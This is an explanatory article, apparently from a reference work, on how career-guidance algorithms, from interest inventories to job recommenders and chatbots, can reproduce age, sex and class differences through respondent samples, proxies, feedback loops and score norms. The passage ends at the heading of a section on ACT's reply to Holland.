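# Age, Sex and Class Bias in Algorithmic Career Guidance

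## What is algorithmic career guidance, and whose answers does it learn from?

Career guidance is help with choosing an occupation, a course of study or a job. It is algorithmic when a fixed procedure, nowadays a computer program, uses information about a person to suggest occupations, courses or vacancies. Psychologists were already scoring paper questionnaires this way in the 1920s. The technology has changed much more since then than the basic idea, which is to compare a new person with earlier ones. The earlier people's answers, stated occupations, clicks or profiles make up the system's respondent data. If people who gave similar answers to the new person's became accountants, the system suggests accountancy.

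Men and women, older and younger people, and the children of surgeons and of cleaners have tended to enter different occupations, partly from preference and partly because of what was open to them. A system that learns from their records can reproduce both kinds of difference, and the person reading its suggestions cannot tell the two apart.

### Four kinds of system

| System | What the person supplies | Respondent data | What comes back |
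|---|---|---|---|
| Interest inventory | Ratings of how much they would like various activities | Answers of earlier test-takers, often with their occupations | Interest scores and a list of occupations |
| Job or course recommender | A profile or CV, searches, clicks, grades | Profiles and behaviour of earlier users or students | A ranked list of vacancies or courses |
| Public employment service tool | A registration record: age, education, work history, time out of work | Records of earlier jobseekers and whether they found work | An estimated chance of finding work, or suggested vacancies and training |
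| Chatbot | A question or self-description in ordinary language | The text in a language model's training data, which people mostly wrote for other purposes | Advice in prose |

The *O\*NET Interest Profiler*, a free inventory from the National Center for O\*NET Development, is typical of the first kind. It has 60 questions, or 30 on a phone, and returns matching careers from O\*NET, the U.S. Department of Labor's database of more than 900 occupations. Course and career recommenders for students use what *Artificial intelligence in education* (Trujillo, Pozo and Suntaxi, 2025) calls historical and behavioural data.

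The four overlap. Job advertisements rarely state which interests a job would suit, so in *JPLink*, Silva, Lo and Lim (2020) trained a model to infer them from the title and description. This lets a job recommender match on interests, as an inventory does. In *Predicting Vocational Interests through an AI-based Chatbot*, Li (2023) tried to infer interest scores from what people typed in conversation. Austria's public employment service launched its own career chatbot in 2024.

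### Matching one profile with another

Many inventories use the psychologist John Holland's scheme, usually called RIASEC after the initials of the six types into which it sorts both people and work: Realistic (practical work with tools, machines or animals), Investigative (research and analysis), Artistic, Social (helping and teaching), Enterprising (leading and selling) and Conventional (orderly work with records and figures). *VIBE-Bench* (2026), a test of personalised language models, uses the 180-item long form of the O\*NET inventory among its materials. In that form, "Compose or arrange music" counts towards Artistic and "Teach disabled people work and living skills" towards Social. Adding up the answers for each type gives a person six scores. Each occupation also has six scores, and profile matching looks for the occupations whose scores are most similar to the person's.

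The Myers-Briggs Company's *The General Occupational Themes*, part of the manual for the Strong Interest Inventory, describes a person who scores Realistic 44, Investigative 46, Artistic 49, Social 52, Enterprising 57 and Conventional 43, where 50 is the average. The highest score always supplies the first letter of the person's code. The second- and third-highest scores add letters only if they reach 50, so this person's code is ES. A simple system could then look up occupations with the same code.

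O\*NET's tools compare the whole profile instead. *Career Returns within the O\*NET Interest Profiler Tools* (Lewis and Morris, 2025) describes the index as a correlation, which is +1 when two profiles rise and fall together and −1 when one is the mirror image of the other. Here is the same person beside two invented occupations, scored on O\*NET's scale of 1 to 7.

| | R | I | A | S | E | C | Correlation with the person |
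|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 44 | 46 | 49 | 52 | 57 | 43 | |
| Occupation A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Occupation B | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | −0.78 |

The first figure is 52.5 divided by about 57.7. The 52.5 comes from subtracting each profile's average from its six scores, multiplying these differences pair by pair and adding the products. The 57.7 is the square root of the two profiles' sums of squared differences multiplied together, √(141.5 × 23.5). Occupation A goes near the top of the list and B near the bottom.

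A correlation reflects the shape of a profile but not its height. If you add ten points to all six of this person's scores, the list does not change, so somebody who likes nearly everything and somebody who likes nearly nothing can get identical suggestions. Researchers have not settled on the best index. *Comparing methods of measuring interest fit* (Granillo-Velasquez, Hoff and colleagues, 2025) compared profile correlations with three other indices as predictors of satisfaction with a career choice, in a sample of 257,320 Americans. The scores behind all these indices also depend on earlier respondents, because a score of 57 is high only in comparison with other people's scores. Whether the comparison should be with everybody or only with people of the same sex is an old dispute.

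### Scales keyed to people already in the job

An older technique does not use the six types. Edward Strong, a psychologist at Stanford, asked men whether they would like, dislike or be indifferent to 420 items, and looked for the answers that distinguished each occupation from the rest. In *Procedure for Scoring an Interest Test*, Strong (1930) works through the first item, the job of stage actor. Of 575 engineers, 9 per cent said they would like it, compared with 25 per cent of 3,920 "men in general".

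Strong turned that gap into a weight in two steps. He first computed phi, a measure of association for two-by-two tables:

φ = (0.25 × 0.91 − 0.75 × 0.09) / √(0.34 × 1.66) = 0.16 / 0.75 = 0.213

He then scaled it by the spread of the answers, 0.375, and multiplied by ten:

weight = 10 × 0.213 / ((1 − 0.213²) × 0.375) ≈ 6

The weight is negative because the idea of acting appeals less to engineers than to other men. The same method gives a weight of +4 for disliking the idea and −1 for indifference. A man's engineering score is the sum of the weights for his answers to the whole questionnaire.

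The weights came from the labelled answers of people who had filled in the form, so they required no theory of why engineers, for example, have little interest in acting. A programmer today would call this training a classifier. Strong's "men in general" were 3,071 men from 27 professions and occupations plus 849 college seniors, and he did not claim that they represented American men. The encyclopedia entry *Vocational Interest Testing* describes the inventory's reference group as people in occupations that college graduates normally enter. Young people heading for the skilled trades had a separate instrument, the Minnesota Vocational Interest Inventory. Sex and class therefore shaped the group with which test-takers were compared.

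Strong himself thought the scale for certified public accountants penalized people too heavily for not knowing about the job. Liking the item "C.P.A." added 30 points, and being indifferent to it subtracted 9. A young man who ought to go into accountancy but had never heard of it would probably mark himself indifferent and score 39 points lower than if he had marked that he liked it. The penalty presumably falls hardest on people who have never met an accountant at home or at school, so class can affect the score even though the form has no question about it.

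The current version of the inventory works the same way, but with far more people and better statistics. The Myers-Briggs Company's *The Occupation Similarity Scales* covers 321 occupations. For each one, a penalised regression (a method that shrinks weak weights, some of them to zero) separates people in the occupation from a reference sample of 100,000 workers. Of 233 candidate items, the scale for computer programmers keeps 49 and the scale for cashiers keeps 214. Earlier editions had separate scales for each sex, but the occupation samples now combine men and women. They still include only people who are at least somewhat satisfied with their line of work. Sample sizes vary widely, with 13,889 cashiers but only 107 general dentists.

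### What machine learning changed

Song, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating machine learning's capacity to enhance the prediction of career choices*, compared machine learning with profile matching, using 81,267 people's answers about their interests. They tested how well each method predicted the occupations of employed people and the occupations unemployed people aspired to. Machine learning was more accurate overall on both tasks. It did especially well on common job categories but predicted rare ones less often than they occurred.

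We would expect that unevenness from a program designed to predict occupations as accurately as possible. Suppose that of 100 respondents with nearly the same answers, 30 work in sales and two are archivists. A program that must name one occupation, and is scored only on whether it is right, will name sales every time. Profile matching doesn't favor common occupations in this way, because a person's correlation with the archivist profile doesn't depend on how many archivists there are. So a more accurate system may well suggest a narrower range of occupations, and higher overall accuracy is not in itself a reason to prefer it for guidance.

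Accuracy is not always high either. The best model in Listyg and McDonald's (2020) *Using Machine Learning to Improve Interest Inventory Hit Rates* named a student's college major correctly 45 per cent of the time. It was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Fokkema, Iliescu and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning and Prediction in Psychological Assessment*, used 55,593 graduates' answers to 48 RIASEC items on a public website to predict which of them had majored in psychology. Ordinary logistic regression, lightly penalised where that helped, did very well, and more flexible methods often improved on it only marginally. Fokkema and colleagues also warned that visitors to such a website are probably not a random sample of any well-defined population. If the choice of algorithm matters this little, the mix of respondents deserves at least as much attention.

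O\*NET used machine learning for a different purpose, to profile the occupations that people are matched with. In *Using Machine Learning to Develop Occupational Interest Profiles and High-Point Codes*, Putka, Dahlke and colleagues (2023) started with 974 occupations that trained raters had scored on the six types between 2008 and 2013. They converted each occupation's title, description and task list into numbers that represent the meaning of the text, and fitted models to predict the raters' scores from those numbers. Experts then rated 269 occupations afresh, and another model learned to correct the remaining errors using alternative job titles. This produced profiles for 923 occupations.

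For occupations left out of the training data, the predictions correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.89 on average, ranging from 0.77 for Conventional to 0.93 for Social. That is about as consistent as the averaged ratings of three experts. The model's top interest for an occupation matched the experts' 79 per cent of the time and was among the experts' top two 93 per cent of the time.

Putka and colleagues considered averaging the interests of the people who do each job, but rejected this because they wanted to describe the work and argued that such an average describes the workers. If nine in ten people in a trade are men, an average of the workers' interests mostly reflects men's interests, but a rating of the trade's tasks need not. Raters may still have a typical worker in mind when they score a job, but the data don't include any worker's sex, age or background. The Strong's occupation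 scales, by contrast, describe only the workers.

The O\*NET profiles also need little human review once the models exist. For the first update, Javalagi and Dahlke (2026), in *Updates to Occupational Interest Profiles and High-Point Codes for the O\*NET Program*, re-scored 871 occupations whose descriptions had changed. Their criteria flagged 39 for review, and one expert reviewed them and revised 11. Realistic is the leading interest in 361 of the 871 occupations and Artistic in 28, so anyone with mainly artistic interests has far fewer close matches than someone with mainly realistic interests.

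### Predicting a career and suggesting one

Song and colleagues' model and the Interest Profiler use the same sort of answers, but the model predicts which occupation a person will end up in, while the Interest Profiler suggests occupations worth her time to look into. A suggestion can be good even if she never enters that occupation, and it may be most useful when she would never have thought of it.

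Publishers of inventories describe the second aim. Psychometrics' *Career Interest Profiler* (2026) promises to "expand your options, rather than limit them". The National Center for O\*NET Development's *O\*NET Interest Profiler User Agreement* tells employers and training programmes not to screen applicants with the results. Researchers often judge these instruments by the first aim because it is much easier to measure. Strong followed up Stanford's 1927 seniors two years after they took his test. Of those who were sure they had settled on their life's work, 50 per cent were in the occupation for which they had scored highest. He cautioned that a procedure good at separating adults in different occupations might not suit young men who did not yet know what careers existed.

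The difference matters most where a group has been rare in an occupation. If few girls with strong mechanical interests have become mechanics, a model that leaves "mechanic" off such a girl's list will make more accurate predictions than one that includes it, but it will give worse guidance. Kiki Leutner, a business psychologist at University College London, similarly told Nautilus that data from a study linking Twitter users' personalities to their occupations show where extroverted people work, but that this does not mean they are better in those roles.

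Learning only from satisfied people, as the Strong does, helps keep regretted choices from becoming recommendations. So does predicting satisfaction itself, as *Predicting student satisfaction in career choices using machine learning* proposes. Both remedies are partial because the data still lack answers from people who would have been happy in a job they never entered.

### How the data record sex, age and class

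Respondents usually report their sex by ticking a box and their age as a number of years. *Technical Supplement for the Strong 244 Assessment* (Morris and Thompson, 2026) describes a reference sample of 50,000 women and 50,000 men. The questionnaire has offered a non-binary answer since 2020, but the supplement does not yet report analyses for people who choose it. Respondents may now skip the question about sex because the scoring does not use it. Everyone in the sample is at least 18 and in work, and the average age is 36.5, so a school pupil who takes the inventory is compared with working adults, most of them much older.

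Class, meaning a person's social and economic background, is mostly missing from the data. Researchers who measure it usually ask about parents' occupation, education or income, but Morris and Thompson break their sample down by gender, age, ethnicity, education and occupation, not by family background. The respondents' own education is a poor substitute. About 51 per cent of the sample hold at least a bachelor's degree, and the breakdown does not distinguish a cleaner's daughter from a surgeon's daughter with the same degree. Education is also a poor measure of class for a fifteen-year-old, who has not yet finished it.

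A thesis by Gogebakan at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, is an exception. It examines students' choices of careers in science and technology, and reports that socioeconomic status played a critical role in those choices while gender had no significant effect. One thesis cannot establish a general pattern. However, a developer with data on sex but not class could not have found this result, and cannot directly check whether the system's suggestions differ between rich and poor people.

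## How do age, sex and class enter a recommendation?

A guidance system can give men and women, or rich and poor people, different suggestions without collecting anyone's sex or background. The difference can come from who answered the questionnaire, which questions it included, or what the developer counted as a right answer. It can also come from inputs that stand in for sex, age or class, from the clicks of earlier users, or from the text used to train a language model. Real systems usually combine several of these, so invented numbers make it easier to see how each one works.

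### One job, 2,000 people

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women say whether they like repairing machines, and a developer later records who became a technician.

| | Like repairing machines | Became technicians | Don't like it | Became technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 180 (30%) | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| Women | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 8 (1%) |

The developer fits a model that estimates a new person's chance of becoming a technician, and suggests the job to anyone who scores at least 20 per cent. A sex-blind model uses only the answer about machines. Of the 800 people who said yes, 200 became technicians, so everyone who says yes scores 25 per cent. Everyone who says no scores 2.3 per cent. The model therefore suggests the job to 60 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women.

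A sex-aware model uses the answer and the person's sex. Men who say yes now score 30 per cent and women who say yes score 10 per cent. The same 600 men get the suggestion, but no women do, including the 20 who became technicians.

The sex-aware model predicts better, because its scores match what happened in each group, while the blind model's 25 per cent is too high for women and too low for men. But the sex-aware model gives worse guidance to a woman who likes machines. Deleting the sex column restores her suggestion and gives her the same result as a man with the same answer. Men still get the suggestion three times as often as women, because they said yes three times as often. Whether that difference is a fault depends on why people answered as they did, which the data don't show.

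### Who answered

The mix of respondents can change the result for everybody. If only 250 men had answered alongside the 1,000 women, with the same tastes and careers as before, 150 men and 200 women would have said yes, and 65 of those 350 would have become technicians. The blind model's score for a yes would drop to 18.6 per cent, and the model would not suggest the job to anybody.

Samples become unbalanced because people choose whether to take part. Herlitz, Frostegård and colleagues (2026), in *The power of many small sex differences in cognition, personality, and interests*, recruited Swedes aged 35 to 45, largely through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. After about two weeks they showed the advertisements only to men, which evened out the numbers of men and women somewhat but did not correct the imbalance in education. In the final sample, 89 per cent of the women and 74 per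 cent of the men had at least three years of higher education. In the general population, only 61 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men have any education after upper secondary school. Participants needed a computer, typically spent 42 minutes on the tasks and received no pay, which presumably made taking part easier for office workers than for bus drivers. A guidance system built on such a sample would have little information about how people without degrees answer.

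Volunteers' answers can still help check an official profile. McChesney, Behrend and Glosenberg (2022), in *Stereotypical descriptions of computer science career interests are not representative*, compared O\*NET's interest profile for computer science with the interests of 500 people working in the field. They were randomly sampled from a career survey on Time magazine's website that drew more than 80,000 responses. Only 30 per cent had interests resembling the O\*NET profile, which is low on Social and Artistic. The reported shares imply that this group included nearly two-fifths of the men but only about a fifth of the women. Another 20 per cent of the sample had mainly artistic interests, and 72 per cent of them were women. Profile matching would probably rank computing low for these women, although they already work in it.

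The survey's exact percentages may not hold for computer scientists in general. About 44 per cent of the 500 respondents were women, in a field where women are often a small minority, and McChesney and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have attracted programmers from creative industries. The weaker claim, that a single profile describes many people in the occupation badly, still seems safe.

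Respondents' age matters too, because interests shift as people grow up. *Age and gender differences in Brazilian adolescents’ vocational interests* covers 234,857 middle and high school students. Older adolescents scored higher than younger ones on Conventional interests and on Enterprising interests, which leveled off after middle school. The study did not follow the same students over time, but it suggests that a twelve-year-old may get fewer business and office jobs on her list than she would at seventeen. If the system scores her against working adults, some of what looks like her individual taste may just reflect her age.

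### What the questionnaire asked

In the blind technician model, men and women can receive the suggestion at different rates only because they answer yes at different rates. Whoever writes the questions therefore partly determines this difference, since a question that men and women answered yes to equally often would lead to equal rates of suggestions.

An interest inventory that mostly asks about things will separate men from women more than one that mostly asks about people. In Herlitz and colleagues' study, men scored 1.11 standard deviations higher than women on interest in things, measured with items such as "trying to fix your own toaster". Women scored 0.37 higher on interest in people, and the gap on openness was 0.10. The larger gap alone is no reason to drop items about things, since an interest in fixing things is relevant to whether someone would enjoy a job that consists of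 it.

A subtler problem is that people with the same interest can answer an item differently because of their group, which psychologists call differential item functioning. "Repairing machines" may make one person think of a car workshop and another of a sewing machine. A woman who enjoys working out why a device has stopped, but pictures an oily garage full of men, may answer no. The blind model then gives her 2.3 per cent, the same score as somebody who hates the work. Class can have the same effect, as with Strong's accountancy item.

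### What counts as the right answer

The developer in the example treats the job as right for respondents who became technicians and wrong for those who didn't. If the women who liked machines had entered the trade at the men's rate, 60 of them would be technicians instead of 20. The other 40 all have a zero in the last column, whether they found work they liked better, never heard of an apprenticeship, or applied to a workshop that didn't want a woman.

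Job platforms more often learn from clicks, applications or hires, which already differ by sex. In *The Gender Application Gap*, Fluchtmann, Glenny and colleagues (2024) studied the job applications of all Danish recipients of unemployment insurance. Men and women with similar recorded characteristics applied for noticeably different jobs, and these differences could explain more than 70 per cent of the gender wage gap that remained after accounting for other observed differences. Lochner and Merkl similarly found that women in Germany were less likely than men to apply to high-wage firms that demand a lot of flexibility, but about as likely to be hired when they did.

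A model trained on the German applications would rank those firms low for women, while a model trained on the success rate of applications might not. I would not say the second model always gives better guidance, because Lochner and Merkl also found that among women, mothers have the largest earnings penalties relative to men in these jobs, and some women may have good reasons to avoid them.

Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, argue that clicks, applications and hires are all imperfect guides to what benefits a jobseeker. From a model of job search they derive a different score, the value to a person of coming across a given vacancy:

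Γ = p × σ × log(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

Here p is the chance that an application succeeds, Δ is how far the job's value to the person exceeds the minimum needed to make applying worthwhile, and σ measures how much tastes vary in ways the system cannot observe. The researchers ran two randomised experiments with the French public employment service. The first compared two existing algorithms, separately and in combination. The second tested new rankings informed by the model, which drew substantially more clicks and applications than the two existing algorithms.

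Past barriers can affect even this score, through p. Suppose employers are half as likely to hire a 58-year-old as a 35-year-old with the same skills. Then p halves for the older person, and Γ falls by more than half, because a lower chance of success also raises the minimum that makes an application worthwhile. The vacancy moves down her list, which may spare her a wasted application but also lets the employers' preference shape her advice.

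How an institution uses a prediction also matters. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) discusses tools that employment services use to predict long-term unemployment. The Flemish service has used its scores to contact the people at highest risk first. A service that used the same scores but gave no help to people with "poor prospects" could reproduce long-standing inequalities.

### Inputs that stand in for sex, age or class

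A proxy is an input that indirectly gives information about sex, age or class. Suppose the technician questionnaire also asks whether people have taken dance classes. Among people who like repairing machines, 60 per cent of the women and 5 per cent of the men have. Dancing is irrelevant to the job, and within each sex, people who have taken dance classes become technicians exactly as often as those who haven't.

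A model with no sex column can still pick up a connection with sex through other data, in this case whether a person dances. Of the people who like machines, 150 dance (120 women and 30 men), and 21 of them, or 14 per cent, became technicians. Among the 650 who don't dance, the figure is 27.5 per cent. With the cut-off still at 20 per cent, the model now suggests the job to 57 per cent of all men and 8 per cent of all women. Most of the women who regained the suggestion when the developer deleted the sex column have lost it again, as have the 30 men who dance.

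A biography can reveal a person's sex even without a first name or pronouns. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies and trained programs to predict each person's occupation from the text. They then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, another program could still identify the person's sex 65 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Words such as "husband" and "mother" helped, and the occupation model gave the word "women" more weight once the pronouns were gone. The deletions narrowed the gaps between the sexes but did not close them, with almost no loss of accuracy.

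Psychological measurements carry even more information about sex. Herlitz and colleagues gave their 2,767 participants 13 tests and questionnaires. Six measured verbal fluency, memory for words and faces, recognition of emotions and two spatial skills. Five measured personality traits, and two measured interest in people and in things. The researchers used logistic regression to predict each person's sex, adding the measures in four steps.

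| Measures in the model | Sex predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Verbal skills, memory and emotion recognition | 61% |
| Plus spatial skills | 73% |
| Plus personality | 77% |
| Plus interests | 80% |

Always guessing "female" would have been right about 54 per cent of the time. Most of the individual differences were small, and the accuracy came from adding them up. Without three of the strongest predictors, the model still got about 70 per cent right.

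Herlitz and colleagues also looked up the share of women in each participant's occupation. Their model estimated that a man with a typical male profile worked in an occupation that was 43.4 per cent female, and a woman with a typical female profile in one that was 61.5 per cent female, a gap of 18.1 percentage points. Changing only the profile moved the estimate by about 9.6 points, and changing only the person's sex moved it by about 8.5. The study cannot establish that the profile causes the choice of occupation, and the part of the gap linked to sex alone could include discrimination, family expectations or unmeasured traits.

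The most useful result for a developer may be that adding sex to the 13 other measures raised an index of the model's fit to the occupational data only from 0.204 to 0.220. Leaving out the sex column therefore removes little of the information a model could use. As the dancers show, a career model can reconstruct sex without anyone intending it. It would not necessarily do so as accurately as a model built for that purpose, since it picks up only what helps to predict occupations.

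Class and age travel in the same way, often through inputs that a guidance system can hardly do without:

- **Schooling.** Someone's qualifications affect which jobs are open to her. The name of her school may also indicate what her parents earn, and a pupil whose school taught no physics has no physics grade to enter.
- **Postcode.** A job recommender needs it to find vacancies within reach, but it also indicates roughly what homes nearby cost.
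- **Hobbies.** Sailing and skiing take money. A system that works from Facebook likes, as some experimental career recommenders do, takes in many such clues at once.
- **Length of career.** Someone with 30 years of work behind her is at least in her mid-forties, whether or not the form has a box for age. A long break may also point to a mother who stayed at home.

How much a postcode, school name or qualification reveals about a person's age, sex or class depends on the place and the data. A postcode says little about class where rich and poor people live on the same streets. Developers can usually drop a school's name without making the recommendations much worse, but if they drop qualifications too, the system may suggest vacancies the person isn't qualified for.

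### Clicks that shape the next suggestions

Questionnaire data stay the same until somebody collects more, but a job platform produces new data every day, partly through its own suggestions. In *Recommending Dream Jobs in a Biased Real World*, Fawaz (2019), then an engineer at LinkedIn, explains that the site's recommender learned to predict whether a member would apply for a job, but could record clicks and applications only for jobs it had displayed. Gathering more data of the same kind does not fill that gap. People also click more on whatever is at the top of the page, so a job's high rank produces some of the clicks that appear to justify it.

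In the technician example, the sex-aware model shows the job to 600 men and no women. No woman can click on it, so the next model learns from data in which only men showed interest. Even if every woman who likes machines now wanted the job, the click data would not show it.

Such a loop can form without a sex column in the data. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, built a recommender from jobseekers' click histories and tested it on Sweden's largest online job board. It used collaborative filtering, which suggests jobs that people with similar histories clicked on. If women's histories mostly resemble other women's, the recommender will mostly show them jobs that other women clicked on. Jobseekers who received the recommendations were more likely to click on those jobs and apply for them, so the suggestions change the behaviour from which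 later versions learn.

De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated how an imbalance might grow. Women made up 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in their test data. One of their models, with names and pronouns left in, correctly identified 71 per cent of the male surgeons but only 54.5 per cent of the female ones, so women made up 11.6 per cent of the surgeons it identified. If recruiters drew the next pool only from those surgeons and the model's error rates stayed the same, the women's share would fall to about 9 per cent. The researchers' own simulations over ten rounds also showed imbalances compounding.

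A feedback loop can even create an imbalance where none existed. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated content platform where a new user replaces each one who leaves. Neither of its two user groups was underrepresented at first, but one ended up with 8.9 per cent of the users. Both results come from simulations. In a real labour market, people also hear of jobs from friends, teachers and other websites, which should weaken the loop.

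### What language models learn from text

Much of the text from which chatbots learn about occupations mentions men more often than women. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, could examine this directly because the developers of OLMo, an open language model, published its training data. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in the same sentences as the job title. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones.

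They then had the model write about the same occupations and measured how far the results were from an even split between the sexes. The average distance was 0.25 in the training text, equivalent to a 75–25 split, and 0.35 in the output of the base model, equivalent to 85–15. The base model, which had only learned to continue text, had exaggerated the imbalance. Further training on example conversations reduced the distance to 0.21. In a version with an additional round of training on preferred answers, the distance was 0.25, but women were now overrepresented in most occupations.

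Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed the newer OLMo 3 through four stages of training. They asked each version for stories about people in 15 occupations without stating the person's sex, and used another model to classify the characters in the resulting 9,600 stories. Female characters became more common after every stage:

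| Stage of training | Odds of a female character, relative to the base model | 95% interval | Share of women if the base model's were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 73% |
| Tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 76% |

Most of the change came with the first stage, and the later increases are less certain because the intervals overlap so much. The base model had already learned in its initial training to associate some jobs with men and others with women, and this kind of bias survived all three stages of later training. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses the most likely. If "bias" instead means a departure from the actual workforce, later training increased it for most of these occupations, because the stories already contained more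 women than American labour statistics would imply.

That starting point differs from that of the older OLMo, whose base model wrote about too few women, so neither pattern holds for all language models. Gadhia and colleagues could not find the cause in the example answers, where female words were only 7.7 per cent more common than male ones and mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male.

When the prompt did state the character's sex, stories about men became much more varied in content after each stage of further training. Stories about women became only slightly more varied after the first stage and showed no clear gain over the base model after the other two. A model can therefore feature more women and still give them a narrower range of lives. These results come from stories rather than career advice, so they don't show how often a chatbot would suggest, for example, carpentry to a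 woman.

Class cues affect language models too. In Gadhia and colleagues' stories, a university degree made the portrayal of a person 0.54 standard deviations more favourable, compared with a difference of 0.20 between women and men in the base model. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) put work-related questions to three small open models and added a line about the user, such as having a high or low income. The reading level of the answers varied with income in all three models, but hardly with race or sex. Stating the user's occupation generally reduced the differences. Because the prompts stated the user's income, the experiment did not test whether a model would infer it from a school or a postcode.

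Language models now influence questionnaires too. O\*NET is adding detailed ratings of the activities people are likely to enjoy in each occupation. Liu, Putka and colleagues (2026), in *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Basic Interest Ratings*, had language models produce the first ratings for every occupation, then used a smaller set of expert ratings to check and adjust them. If the models associate an occupation with one sex, that association could affect the first ratings, and the experts would be best able to catch it in the occupations they rated themselves.

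## Should an interest score be compared with everyone's or with one's own sex?

Edward Strong built his inventory in the 1920s from men's answers, and in 1933 he published a separate form for women. For the next four decades, men and women filled in different questionnaires and received scores for different lists of occupations. The psychologist David Campbell merged the two forms in 1974. By then a commission of guidance specialists had reported on sex bias in interest measurement, and Congress had passed Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in education, whose regulations came to cover counselling tests.

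Even when men and women filled out the same form, they answered many questions differently, so whoever scored it had to decide whose answers to compare a person's score with. Hanson, Prediger and Schussel (1977), in *Development and Validation of Sex-Balanced Interest Inventory Scales*, report that on about half the items in traditional inventories, the shares of men and women answering "like" differed by more than 15 percentage points. For example, most men but few women said they would like to repair a car.

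In 1974 the US National Institute of Education, a federal research agency, published guidelines on sex bias in career inventories. According to Su, Rounds and Armstrong's *Men and Things, Women and People* (2009), the most controversial recommendation was that men and women should score alike on an inventory's scales as far as validity allowed. Researchers at the American College Testing Program (ACT) supported this, and John Holland, who devised the six RIASEC types, opposed it. Each side had its own inventory on the market. They were probably the first people to argue about what would now be called fairness in career algorithms.

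### The same answers, scored four ways

In an invented example, a form lists 20 mechanical and 20 helping activities, and someone ticks eight mechanical and 14 helping ones. The average woman ticks four mechanical and 14 helping activities, and the average man ticks ten of each. Within each sex, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is four ticks on both lists. The norms convert the ticks on each list into a score, on a scale where the comparison group averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10.

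| Compared with | Mechanical | Helping | Stronger interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (raw score) | 8 ticks | 14 ticks | Helping |
| Everyone (combined norms) | 52 | 54 | Helping |
| Women | 60 | 50 | Mechanical |
| Men | 45 | 60 | Helping |

Same-sex norms compare a woman with women and a man with men, so this form would point a woman towards mechanical work and a man with identical answers towards helping people. Raw scores and combined norms ignore sex, so each gives both people the same advice. Unlike raw scores, combined norms adjust for people in general ticking more helping activities than mechanical ones, which is why the form's mechanical and helping scores come out so close under them.

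### How differently men and women answer

*Vocational Interests in the United States* (Morris, 2016) provides the largest set of figures, based on the answers of 1,283,110 Americans aged 14 to 63 who took the Strong online between 2005 and 2014. Morris worked for CPP, which published the Strong. The usual measure of a difference between two groups is d, the gap between their averages in standard deviations.

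| Type | Who scored higher | d |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Men | 1.14 |
| Investigative | Men | 0.32 |
| Conventional | Men | 0.23 |
| Enterprising | Men | 0.22 |
| Social | Women | 0.38 |
| Artistic | Women | 0.19 |

By the usual rule of thumb, only the Realistic gap is large. Morris also combined all six interest types into a single distance between the sexes, which was 1.61 after correcting for measurement error, and converted it to an overlap of 27 per cent. That figure is the area the two distributions share as a percentage of the total area they cover. Another common measure, the share of one group's distribution that overlaps with the other's, would give about 42 per cent for the same distance. Critics also object that the method picks whichever combination of scores separates the groups most. Morris answers that the six types were the standard set and that he added no others to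 widen the gap.

The respondents were simply people who took the inventory, and more than half were aged 18 to 22. The size of the gap also depends on the questions asked. In Su and colleagues' meta-analysis of 47 inventories, with 503,188 respondents, the average gap was smaller than Morris's on Realistic (0.84) and larger on Social (0.68).

A gap of 1.14 has large consequences if a system suggests technical jobs only to people with high Realistic scores. Take 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and assume that each sex's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread. Men then average 0.57 standard deviations above the midpoint between the sexes, and women 0.57 below it. To pick out the top fifth of all 2,000 people, the cut-off has to be about 0.98 above the midpoint:

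men above the cut-off = 1 − Φ(0.98 − 0.57) ≈ 34%

women above the cut-off = 1 − Φ(0.98 + 0.57) ≈ 6%

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Therefore, about 340 men and 60 women get the suggestion under combined norms. Under same-sex norms, 200 of each get it, so 140 women gain the suggestion and 140 men lose it. The cut-off is then 1.41 above the midpoint for men and 0.27 above it for women, so a woman at 0.3 gets the suggestion but a man at 1.3 does not. On Social, where the gap is smaller and women score higher, about 25 per cent of women and 15 per cent of men would get the suggestion under combined norms.

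### Holland's case for leaving the difference in

Holland thought that an accurate inventory should show a difference between men's and women's scores. Prediger and Cole (1975), in *Sex-Role Socialization and Employment Realities*, quote his statement that inventories "simply tally the effects of one's life history and heredity". In his view, if girls grow up with less interest in machines, for whatever reason, their scores should reflect that.

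In 1974, Holland and Gary and Linda Gottfredson compared students' interest scores with census figures for employed people who had at least some college education. Of the women, 70 per cent worked in Social occupations, 15 per cent in Enterprising ones and 1 per cent in Realistic ones, compared with 20, 42 and 6 per cent of the men. Holland and the Gottfredsons argued that the share of women who score highest on each type should resemble the share who work in it. Raw scores came much closer to this than same-sex norms did. They concluded that same-sex norms mislead people, especially women, because many are told that their interests suit jobs they usually do not get.

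Another objection to same-sex norms doesn't depend on the census. The woman in the invented example ticked 14 helping activities and only eight mechanical ones, so she may well feel misled if her report puts mechanical work first. That ranking reflects how unusual her mechanical score is among women, and she might reasonably say that she had asked what she would enjoy.

### ACT's reply

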